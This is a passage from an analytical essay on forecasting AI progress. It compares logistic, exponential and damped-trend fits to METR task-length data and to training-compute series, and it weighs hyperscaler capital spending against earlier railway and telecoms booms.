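The choice of scale explains much of this low ceiling. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of task length, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in task length itself, so an error of a few minutes on a recent model counts as much as a huge proportional error on an old one. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 220 minutes and an inflection point in June 2025 can pass through the 39 minutes METR measured for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. That curve gives about 14 seconds for GPT-4, released in March 2023, whereas the measured figure is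 about 4 minutes. This 17-fold miss adds no more to the total squared error than a 4-minute miss on o3.

The curve mostly describes the last few models, all released within about a year. On a logarithmic scale, a logistic can only bend downwards, because its growth rate never rises. METR's data bend slightly upwards, with faster growth since 2024. A logistic fitted to the logarithms would therefore tend to put the ceiling very far above the data, which may explain how two groups could reach opposite conclusions from much the same data.

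Forecasters have long known that the accuracy of a logistic forecast depends on assumptions about its errors. *Forecasting with growth curves: The effect of error structure* (1988) studied this effect and developed a version of the logistic model in which the size of the errors can depend on the level of the series. That version would suit data on the length of tasks AI models can complete, since a ten-minute error is trivial for a model that can do a day's work but not for GPT-4.

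Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. If they measured in minutes, as the size of the errors suggests, typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. But their logistic has three parameters, one more than the exponential, and they scored both curves on the data they had used to fit the logistic. METR had also fitted its curve to minimise a different kind of error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say the comparison isn't fair.

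### Two technologies, two curves

Ge and colleagues also fitted a model with two components, one for a language model's basic abilities and one for reasoning:

task length = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own logistic curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. Ge and colleagues fitted this version to the models' success on individual tasks rather than to task lengths. They put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

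The idea behind the model is plausible. If several technologies multiply one another's effects and mature at different times, a new one can take over as an older one slows, and total growth can look exponential for a long time. Growth ends only when no new technology arrives. METR's paper raises a similar possibility, that training models to act as agents was a one-time boost, after which growth would slow, but it describes faster growth than in 2019–2024 as the more likely result of this training.

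But this model can only predict a plateau, because it has just two components and both have ceilings. As Ge and colleagues say, the real question is whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and we can't tell from the data.

Modis treats breakthroughs differently. He holds that a logistic forecast assumes that the kinds of events that occurred during the fit window will continue. When marketers asked what would happen to his forecast if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened before, and the answer was always "many times". On this view, a curve fitted to years that included the arrival of reasoning models already allows for further advances of that kind, and the trend could plateau even if such advances continued.

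Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile existing forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They also write that continued exponential growth is plausible. But in their abstract, they say that the data do not support exponential growth, which is a stronger claim than saying that a plateau fits the data about as well. For the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they changed their original title to an assertion, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but kept the disclaimer in the abstract.

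### Later models and the implied ceiling

METR's highest measured task length in March 2026 was 11 hours 59 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, more than three times the ceiling of roughly 220 minutes. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Ge and colleagues used results from 170 tasks and METR had since expanded its collection to about 230. But the ceiling could hold only if the new tasks alone had tripled the measured task length.

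Other corrections to the Opus 4.6 figure are also too small on their own to bring it below the ceiling. METR calculates that leaving out publicly available tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost twice the ceiling. Reasonable alternatives to METR's success curve lower recent models' task lengths by up to 35%, which would give just under 8 hours. Noise in the human completion times could account for up to 60% of the figure, which would still leave almost 5 hours. Getting below the ceiling would take several large corrections in the same direction.

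A straight-line forecast at METR's long-run pace would also have been too low. Doubling o1's 39 minutes every 218 days gives about two and a half hours for February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Growth had become faster than the long-run trend, so the result is evidence against the logistic's ceiling but doesn't confirm that the old growth rate would continue.

The two-part model has not had a proper test. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's plot ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, before the forecast plateau begins. The two-part model's forecast was probably too low for Opus 4.6, since its forecasts for that period resemble METR's exponential, but METR has not added a later AI model that could show whether growth then levelled off.

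### Calling the plateau too early

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander's May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists forecasts that predicted a plateau too early, starting with the single logistic fit. A chart in the post plots the next AI model released after the analysis against the curve. The list also includes forecasts that solar installation was about to level off, made year after year while it kept growing, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise. Alexander chose these cases because they were failures, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. He also includes the airspeed record, which did level off, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

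For people who don't understand what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. In one version of the rule, a trend that is T years old has a T ÷ (T + t) chance of lasting another t years. Alexander dates the AI trend to 2019, which makes it seven years old, with a 22% chance of ending within two years. Its chance of lasting another five is 58%, almost the same as the 59% implied by a damped trend with φ = 0.9.

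The answer depends on when the trend started, and Alexander says to count from the last time it changed shape. If that was the acceleration Epoch AI dates to April 2024, the trend was about two years old when he wrote and had about a 50% chance of ending within another two years.

### Different futures from the same data

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's newer data, found that constant exponential growth, two accelerating curves and one that levels off fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. With constant exponential growth, AI agents reach a task length of one month in September 2028 on average. With the accelerating curves, they get there in November 2027 and January 2028, and with the curve that levels off, they almost never do.

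In the comments, someone who works on METR's measure objected that the full record since 2019 would probably favour constant or slightly accelerating growth. The analyst then added the older data and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, although all of them fitted poorly around a kink in the combined record. The credible intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

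An S-shaped curve in the length of tasks that models can complete might come from the tasks instead of the models. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model whose ability improves steadily would therefore move quickly through that range and more slowly after it, which could look like an inflection point. They don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's plot, but a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

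A logistic fitted early in a series is therefore poor evidence that a plateau is near. If the predicted plateau doesn't arrive, that is equally poor evidence against a later one. Opus 4.6's result showed that task length did not stop at four hours, but a ceiling of 100 or 1,000 hours could exist without being clearly visible in the data yet. A forecaster who expects a plateau needs evidence about the ceiling from outside the series. If the ceiling M is known, as on a test scored out of 100%, the fit is much easier because ln(value ÷ (M − value)) rises in a straight line over time. In the invented series, someone who knew that the ceiling was 100 could tell by period 5 that the inflection point was 3.6 periods away.

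## Training compute: the 2018 trend line and what followed

Training compute has no fixed ceiling, and forecasters have extrapolated it since 2018, so several methods can now be compared with what happened. The trend line that OpenAI published that year would have been more than 3,000 times too high by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Two forecasts that start from GPT-3 in 2020 miss by a factor of about three, and damping improves one but worsens the other.

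### OpenAI's trend line

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, drew a trend line through 15 systems. The first was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from September 2012, and the last were DeepMind's Go programs of late 2017. Training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months.

Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. These criteria excluded much important work. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used roughly 1/20,000 of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero. The trend line therefore tracked the most compute-intensive projects, and a few of them largely determined its slope.

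In the post, Amodei and Hernandez gave reasons why the trend could continue for several more years, including specialised chips and better ways to run many chips in parallel, but said that cost and physics would eventually limit it. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but also wrote that past trends can't show how long growth will last. Others expected limits sooner. Ryan Carey, for example, argued that the trend would meet physical and financial limits within the decade, and AI Impacts cited his argument in its reply to the post.

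Nobody at OpenAI forecast GPT-4's compute from the 2018 trend line, but anyone who extended it would have got a figure thousands of times too high. Starting from AlexNet's 5 × 10^17 FLOP, a doubling every 3.4 months gives about 6 × 10^28 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. Starting from AlphaGo Zero's roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP gives 1.1 × 10^29. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so these extrapolations are 3.5 to 3.7 orders of magnitude too high.

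Measurement error explains little of this overshoot. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. If their figure for AlphaGo Zero was three times too high, the true doubling time was 3.7 months, and a forecast based on that rate would still have been about 400 times too high.

The next table starts from AlphaGo Zero and damps the 2018 growth rate of 11.5 times a year, counting part-years in proportion.

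| Method | Forecast for March 2023 (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.1 × 10^29 | 5,500 times too high |
| φ = 0.9 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 140 times too high |
| φ = 0.8 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 9 times too high |
| No change | 2 × 10^23 | 100 times too low |

Damping would have removed most of the error, though with φ = 0.9 the forecast is still slightly worse than assuming no growth. A φ of 0.8 is much more accurate, but the data available in 2018 gave no reason to choose a value that low.

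### Lyzhov's check in 2021

Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) added newer systems to OpenAI's 2018 chart. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once since 2018, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that staying on the trend line would have required a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. That estimate understates the gap, which is about 2,000 times if the line starts at AlexNet and doubles every 3.4 months.

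Lyzhov's result depended on how he read a few papers. An earlier calculation had put AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have roughly continued the trend. Lyzhov arrived at 2 × 10^23, mainly because he counted 12 agents training for 44 days, while the earlier calculation assumed 600 agents training for 14. A commenter then cut the figure to 6 × 10^22, a fortieth of the earlier calculation, because Lyzhov had confused single chips with boards that hold several.

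Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month doubling had ended, but the near-standstill he found was not a new trend. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero had used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and Epoch AI found no other model of similar scale until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. After such an outlier, the record stays flat until other projects catch up, even if their compute is growing quickly. A forecaster who had restarted the trend in 2018, and continued from GPT-3 with one doubling every two years, would have forecast about 8 × 10^23 FLOP for March 2023, which was 25 times too low.

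### Three eras and two trends

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They date a third era from late 2015, with the arrival of large-scale models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest and came mostly from big companies.

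"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, compared with every 3.4 months in OpenAI's analysis. The paper

 covers more systems and a longer period, and it fits a separate trend for large-scale models. It argues that either the longer period or the separate trend is enough to explain the difference. To show this, it splits its data at the date where OpenAI's data ended. The table gives the doubling times in months.

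| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale (from 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaZero (2012–2017) | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| AlphaZero to February 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Whole period | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 |

Over the period OpenAI studied, the larger data set shows nearly the same trend as the 15 systems did, so Amodei and Hernandez had measured past growth correctly.

In the first column, the doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either part because the level of compute drops between them. The line fitted to the first part ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the line fitted to the second part starts at 5 × 10^19, so a single line through both has to be flatter than either. The 5.7-month figure therefore combines fairly fast growth with a fall in the typical size of the models in the sample, and isn't a measure of the growth rate in 2022. The 95% intervals for the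 two parts, 2.8 to 6.2 months and 3.3 to 7.1 months, overlap so much that the data don't show a slowdown across all models.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred the explanation that OpenAI had mixed two trends, one for regular models and one for large-scale models. But they had picked the large-scale models by eye and then set a threshold that reproduced their choice, and they said they were not confident in the distinction. The slower growth among the largest models might have been noise, or it might have come from the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of splitting huge models across many chips, limited budgets, or large models that companies had kept secret.

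The large-scale trend proved too low as a forecast. The main fit for large-scale models has a doubling time of 9.9 months and reaches 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022. Extended thirteen months to GPT-4's release, it gives 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch's estimate for that model. Forecasters who had seen the 2018 line overshoot could therefore have overcorrected twice, once with Lyzhov's standstill and once with the large-scale trend.

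### Forecasting GPT-4 from GPT-3

A fairer comparison starts every method from the same model, GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and came out in late May 2020. In Epoch's data up to June 2020, training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year for all notable models (90% interval 2.7 to 3.8) and 6.9 a year for frontier models (5.9 to 8.0). The table also includes the 2018 rate, the best-known published figure at the time. Each cell gives the forecast for March 2023 and its error against 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

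| Yearly growth | Straight line | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | 8 × 10^24 (2.6 times too low) | 4 × 10^24 (4.6 times too low) | 3 × 10^24 (7.8 times too low) |
| 6.9 times | 7 × 10^25 (3.3 times too high) | 2.5 × 10^25 (1.2 times too high) | 1.1 × 10^25 (1.9 times too low) |
| 11.5 times | 2.8 × 10^26 (14 times too high) | 8 × 10^25 (4 times too high) | 2.8 × 10^25 (1.4 times too high) |

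Compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Damping lowers every forecast, so it reduces the error for the two rates that were faster than this and increases it for the one that was slower. The geometric mean of the straight-line forecasts for 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold annual growth is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost exactly right, but those two rates happened to fall on either side of the actual one.

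The starting point mattered even more than damping. Keeping the 2018 growth rate but starting from GPT-3 instead of AlphaGo Zero cuts the overshoot from a factor of 5,500 to a factor of 14. A forecaster who followed Castle and colleagues' advice to update after a failed forecast would have made the same improvement without having to decide whether the trend had broken.

The frontier growth rate of 6.9 times a year would have been the sensible choice for predicting the largest model, and at that rate damping keeps helping over longer horizons. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The straight line from GPT-3 is 12 times too high, whereas the damped forecast with φ = 0.9 is only 1.2 times too low. At the slower rate of 3.2 times a year, the straight line is 4 times too low and the damped forecast is 21 times too low.

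I would not conclude from this that φ = 0.9 is right for training compute, because GPT-4 and Grok 4 are only two points on one path. Growth was also steadier than the damped forecast assumes. Compute grew 4.5-fold a year up to GPT-4 and about 4-fold a year from there to Grok 4, while the forecast has yearly growth falling from 5.7-fold in the first year to 3.1-fold in the fifth. The forecast came close because its growth rates were too high early and too low later. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the same forecast will be about 18 times too low by May 2030.

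These hindcasts are also imperfect because a forecaster in June 2020 could not have had exactly these two rates. Epoch calculated them in 2024, from a database with three times as many estimates as it had in 2022. GPT-4's compute is itself an estimate. If the true figure were half as large, the hindcast from the slower rate would be nearly right and the one from the faster rate would be almost seven times too high.

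Epoch's own check has a different weakness, because the growth rate it used came from data that included GPT-4. It extended GPT-3's compute at 4 to 5 times a year and got 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's release date. Grok 4 offers a better test, because it came after Epoch's 2024 advice to expect 4- to 5-fold annual growth. Starting from Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra of December 2023, those rates give 4.5 to 6.5 × 10^26 by July 2025, a range that contains Grok 4's estimate. Damping them with φ = 0.9 gives 3.4 to 4.6 × 10^26, which is nearly as good, so 19 months was too short to tell the two methods apart.

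### Growth since GPT-4

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Among the five largest models at any time, training compute has risen about 10,000-fold. Another Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the annual growth factor. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,000-fold at the low end of that interval and 7,800-fold at the high end.

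The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends the central rate in a straight line and says that models in 2030 could use roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's. Damping the trend with φ = 0.9 gives 377 times instead.

Training compute grew steadily at 5 times a year, but which models were largest changed. OpenAI had increased compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of initial training to continue this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. Most other leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, although up to two and a half years had passed since its release.

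Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would have put the *best* model's compute 56 times higher after those two and a half years, a forecast at least 19 times too high for most leading models. Damping the trend with φ = 0.8 would still have made the forecast at least five times too high. The straight line still predicted the *largest* model's compute well.

Epoch expected the gap to close, and predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described Astra as its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing). This suggests Epoch was right, but OpenAI has not published a compute figure.

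The compute used in a training run depends on the number of chips, how long they run and how efficiently they are used. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's training run at 90 to 120 days, without a clear source. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve between 5% and 35% of their top speed, depending on the kind of training. With the same chips, the longest run at the highest efficiency would deliver about nine times as much compute as the shortest run at the lowest.

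As a result, the public record has fallen behind. Epoch's summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Without estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, nobody outside the companies can say whether growth has kept up. A slowdown and greater secrecy would look the same in this series, as Sevilla and colleagues already suspected for 2016 to 2022.

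Estimating missing training compute values from test results is risky. When Epoch compiled a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, it looked for candidates that scored at least as well as models known to exceed that amount. This no longer works well, because a newer model can score higher with less compute, as GPT-5 did against GPT-4.5 on many tasks.

### What counts as training compute

GPT-5 could do this because OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text (pre-training). Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to improve a model's reasoning with far more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let developers cut pre-training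 compute tenfold for the same performance.

A trend fitted to total training compute would have missed both the acceleration in post-training compute and its approaching end. Suppose post-training compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a pace Epoch cites. After four months, the total has risen by only 9%, even though the part driving progress has grown tenfold. After eight months the two parts are equal, and from then on post-training can't keep its pace unless total compute grows almost as fast. Epoch concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year.

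Reinforcement learning also changes how training compute relates to cost and ability. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of their top speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% during pre-training. If a developer moves a fixed number of chip-hours from pre-training to reinforcement learning, measured training compute falls but the cost stays the same. Epoch AI also points out that different kinds of training turn compute into ability at different rates, so their total FLOP isn't a consistent measure of progress.

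Epoch's preferred trend excludes two outliers from 2017, the AlphaGo models, which learned by reinforcement learning on data they generated themselves. This exclusion is awkward because frontier language models increasingly learn the same way. If a future frontier model spends most of its compute on such training, the same rule would exclude it too.

Analysts could also reasonably include or exclude three other kinds of compute when they total what a model's training used. A large model can write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger. OpenAI says other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. Its president, Greg Brockman, said much of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's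 latest* (2026).

The series excludes compute that a model uses after training. Reasoning models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, so developers can improve results by using more compute per answer. The series also leaves out most research compute, because the usual figure covers only the final training run. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

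Forecasters could follow a broader series instead, but its trend would be different. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Five years at the current rate would multiply it by about 100, compared with 3,125 for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presented estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. That series avoids most of the boundary problems, but it is too new for anyone to have tested a forecast on it.

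## Whether investment gives AI growth momentum

Forecasters can look at spending even without compute figures for the newest closed models. AI companies and their suppliers order chips, buildings and electricity long before a model is trained, so forecasters can see part of next year's growth in existing contracts. That is a good reason not to damp a short-term forecast much. The case for damping is stronger for longer-term forecasts, because spending can't keep growing at its present rate and increasingly depends on outside finance.

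### What compute growth consists of

Epoch AI estimated how quickly chip speed, the number of chips and training time have each grown for frontier models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 |

Multiplying the three factors gives growth of 3.6 times a year, a little below the 4.2 times that Epoch measured directly. The figures differ because each factor is missing data for different models.

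Cost data show how much of the growth in compute comes from investment. Epoch AI puts growth in training cost at 3.5 times a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times. Multiplied, these give 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute. But some of the added cost comes from longer runs. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs lengthen about 1.4-fold a year. Dividing that out leaves growth of 2.5 times a year in spending on the chips in use, which accounts for a little over half of compute growth on a logarithmic scale. Investment can give momentum only to that part. Training time will stop contributing sooner than spending, since Epoch considers runs much longer than a year unlikely.

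### The case for momentum

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, though totals vary with the definition. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion for 2025 and says that in February the four expected to spend around $650 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a running tally of company reports, shows that their plans had risen to $720–740 billion by the end of October. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. By Epoch AI's count, these four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their spending is a reasonable guide to the total.

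Cautious forecasts of this spending have recently been too low. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extrapolated growth of 70% a year to reach $770 billion for the five companies in 2026, more than the companies or analysts then projected. The four largest, which don't include Oracle, now expect to spend nearly that much by themselves. Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the research firm Dell'Oro had expected worldwide data-centre capex to reach $1 trillion by 2029, but a year later moved the date to 2026.

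The companies have described their 2027 spending plans without giving totals. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion. If their spending grew at this year's rate of about 78%, it would reach $1.3 trillion.

Contracts support these statements. Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $924 billion of purchase commitments and $131 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not yet started, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). The purchases include video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity, and some payments fall after 2031. Meta will start paying rent on data centres in Texas and Louisiana in 2028 and 2029. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has contracted for roughly $800 billion of it, Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s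 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Some of these agreements are conditional, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, so Anthropic may spend less.

Construction times suggest how far ahead such commitments help with forecasting. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the very large sites that will open by late 2028 should already be under construction or close to it. Work can still be delayed, as when Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

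Growth can slow even when the pipeline is full. OpenAI's data-centre power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, as a damped trend with φ = 0.87 would predict. A forecaster who knows the planned growth rate should use it instead of the past rate.

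### The case for a ceiling

If the four companies' capex kept growing by 78% a year from $730 billion, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029 and $7 trillion in 2030. In February 2026, Axios put all US business investment in buildings, equipment and software at an annual rate of $4.3 trillion. AI could raise economic output enough to support larger sums, but it would have to do so within four years for capex to reach $7 trillion in 2030.

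Total spending is also growing too slowly to support fivefold yearly growth in training compute indefinitely. Capex is growing 70% a year and performance per dollar is growing 49% a year, so the computing power bought grows 2.5-fold a year, which matches Epoch's measured growth in the computing power of chips sold. The largest training runs have grown twice as fast by running longer and using a bigger share of the world's chips.

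That share can't rise forever. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the world total did too, and with chips improving 1.49-fold a year, that would require capex to grow about 2.7-fold a year.

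The five companies' operating cash flow no longer covers their capex, and straight-line extrapolation correctly predicted when this would happen. Epoch AI found that their capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, and projected that capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. A Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* puts capex for the first nine months at $556.9 billion and operating cash flow at $542.9 billion.

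They now rely more on lenders. The five issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The article also reports Bank of America's estimates that the largest cloud companies will have capex of up to $1.16 trillion and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion in 2027. The research company GlobalData warns in IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026) that borrowers could struggle to refinance if demand slows or their hardware becomes obsolete sooner than expected.

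Whether the spending pays for itself depends on AI revenue. Anthropic's figures are the best available because it filed them with the US securities regulator. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes to Bloomberg, is less certain. If it is right, revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, after growing about 2.5-fold in the second. OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing until next year and has published no comparable accounts.

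Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, according to Tom's Hardware. At its third-quarter pace, its revenue would be about $67 billion a year. It can still make those payments if sales keep growing quickly, but a shortfall would affect several companies at once. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centres and power equipment, and would have to pay if tenants could not. The separate contracts therefore protect less against a sudden fall in orders than their number suggests.

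### How two earlier booms ended

Committed spending also kept Britain's railway boom of the 1840s going after confidence had peaked. Railway share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending rose until 1847. Investors had paid only a deposit on their shares, and companies could demand the rest as work went on. By 1850 spending had fallen by more than half, and companies never built about a third of the railways that Parliament had authorised at the height of the boom.

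The US telecoms boom of the late 1990s reversed faster. Technology shares peaked in March 2000. Telecoms companies' capex peaked the same year and had fallen by about half by 2003. Many of these companies had built networks on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that it was roughly doubling each year. Equipment makers had also lent customers the money to buy their products, so when customers failed, the makers lost both sales and loan repayments.

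The railways' commitments supported growth for about two years after share prices peaked, and the telecoms companies' commitments did so for less than one. AI spending has features of both. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's technical investment went on servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% went on data centres. Companies can usually stop ordering equipment sooner than they can abandon a half-built data centre.

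Both booms are famous because they collapsed, so we can't use them to estimate how likely an AI collapse is. They do show that a large order book can delay a downturn in investment without preventing it. Use can also keep growing after investment falls. Internet traffic kept rising after the telecoms crash, and Epoch notes that the stock of AI compute could grow for years even with flat capex.

### A damping parameter that changes with distance

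Using a single φ assumes that growth is equally likely to break in each future year. Investment commitments make a break less likely in the next year or two, but limits on finance make one more likely later. A forecaster can allow for both by using a φ close to 1 for the years the commitments cover and a lower φ after that.

Suppose compute has grown fivefold a year, and φ is 0.97 for the first two years and 0.75 from the third. These values are judgments, not estimates from data. The share of the trend that remains is 0.97 in year one, 0.97² = 0.94 in year two, 0.94 × 0.75 = 0.71 in year three, then 0.53 and 0.40. The forecast growth over the five years is 5 raised to the sum of these shares.

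| Years ahead | Straight line | Constant φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.97, then 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 4.3 times | 4.8 times |
| 2 | 25 | 16 | 22 |
| 3 | 125 | 51 | 67 |
| 4 | 625 | 146 | 158 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 377 | 299 |
| Limit | None | About 2 million | About 2,000 |

The forecast with two values of φ stays near the straight line while existing orders are being delivered. It falls below the constant-φ forecast by year five, and the limits of the two forecasts differ by a factor of a thousand. No constant φ can reproduce the two-value forecast, because a φ low enough for the later years would be too low for the first two years.

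If developers kept spending the same amount on their largest run after a trend break, better chips would still multiply its compute by 1.49 a year. Damping growth towards that rate instead of towards zero growth raises the five-year forecast from 299 to about 535 times the starting level.

Analysts expect a much sharper slowdown in spending. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capex rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying almost flat until 2030. A damped trend would need a constant φ of about 0.42 to end at the same level. Given Dell'Oro's three-year miss, I would give the flat years little weight as a forecast. Analysts may not have taken much care in extending their company models that far.

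### When one error costs more than the other

A planner may have good reason to use a number other than the most accurate forecast. An electricity planner who expects too little compute growth may cause shortages, while a lender who expects too much may finance empty data centres. If the cost rises in proportion to the size of the miss, the best number to plan for is the one that the outcome has this probability of not exceeding:

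cost of forecasting too low ÷ (cost of forecasting too low + cost of forecasting too high)

If being too low costs the electricity planner three times as much as being too high, this probability is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. For a lender whose costs are reversed, it is 25%.

In the example with two values of φ, if growth stops completely after a break, there is a 40% chance that growth lasts all five years and a 29% chance that it lasts two years or less. The electricity planner should prepare for 3,125-fold growth and the lender for 25-fold growth, while the median is 625-fold. All three numbers come from the same probabilities, so neither the planner nor the lender has a reason to change φ. If the planner lowered the chance of a break to justify the higher figure, a lender who relied on that forecast would take on too much risk.

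The unequal costs make no difference over the first two years because growth has a 94% chance of lasting that long. Both planners should prepare for 25-fold growth by then.

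## Adjusting a trend for physical and economic limits

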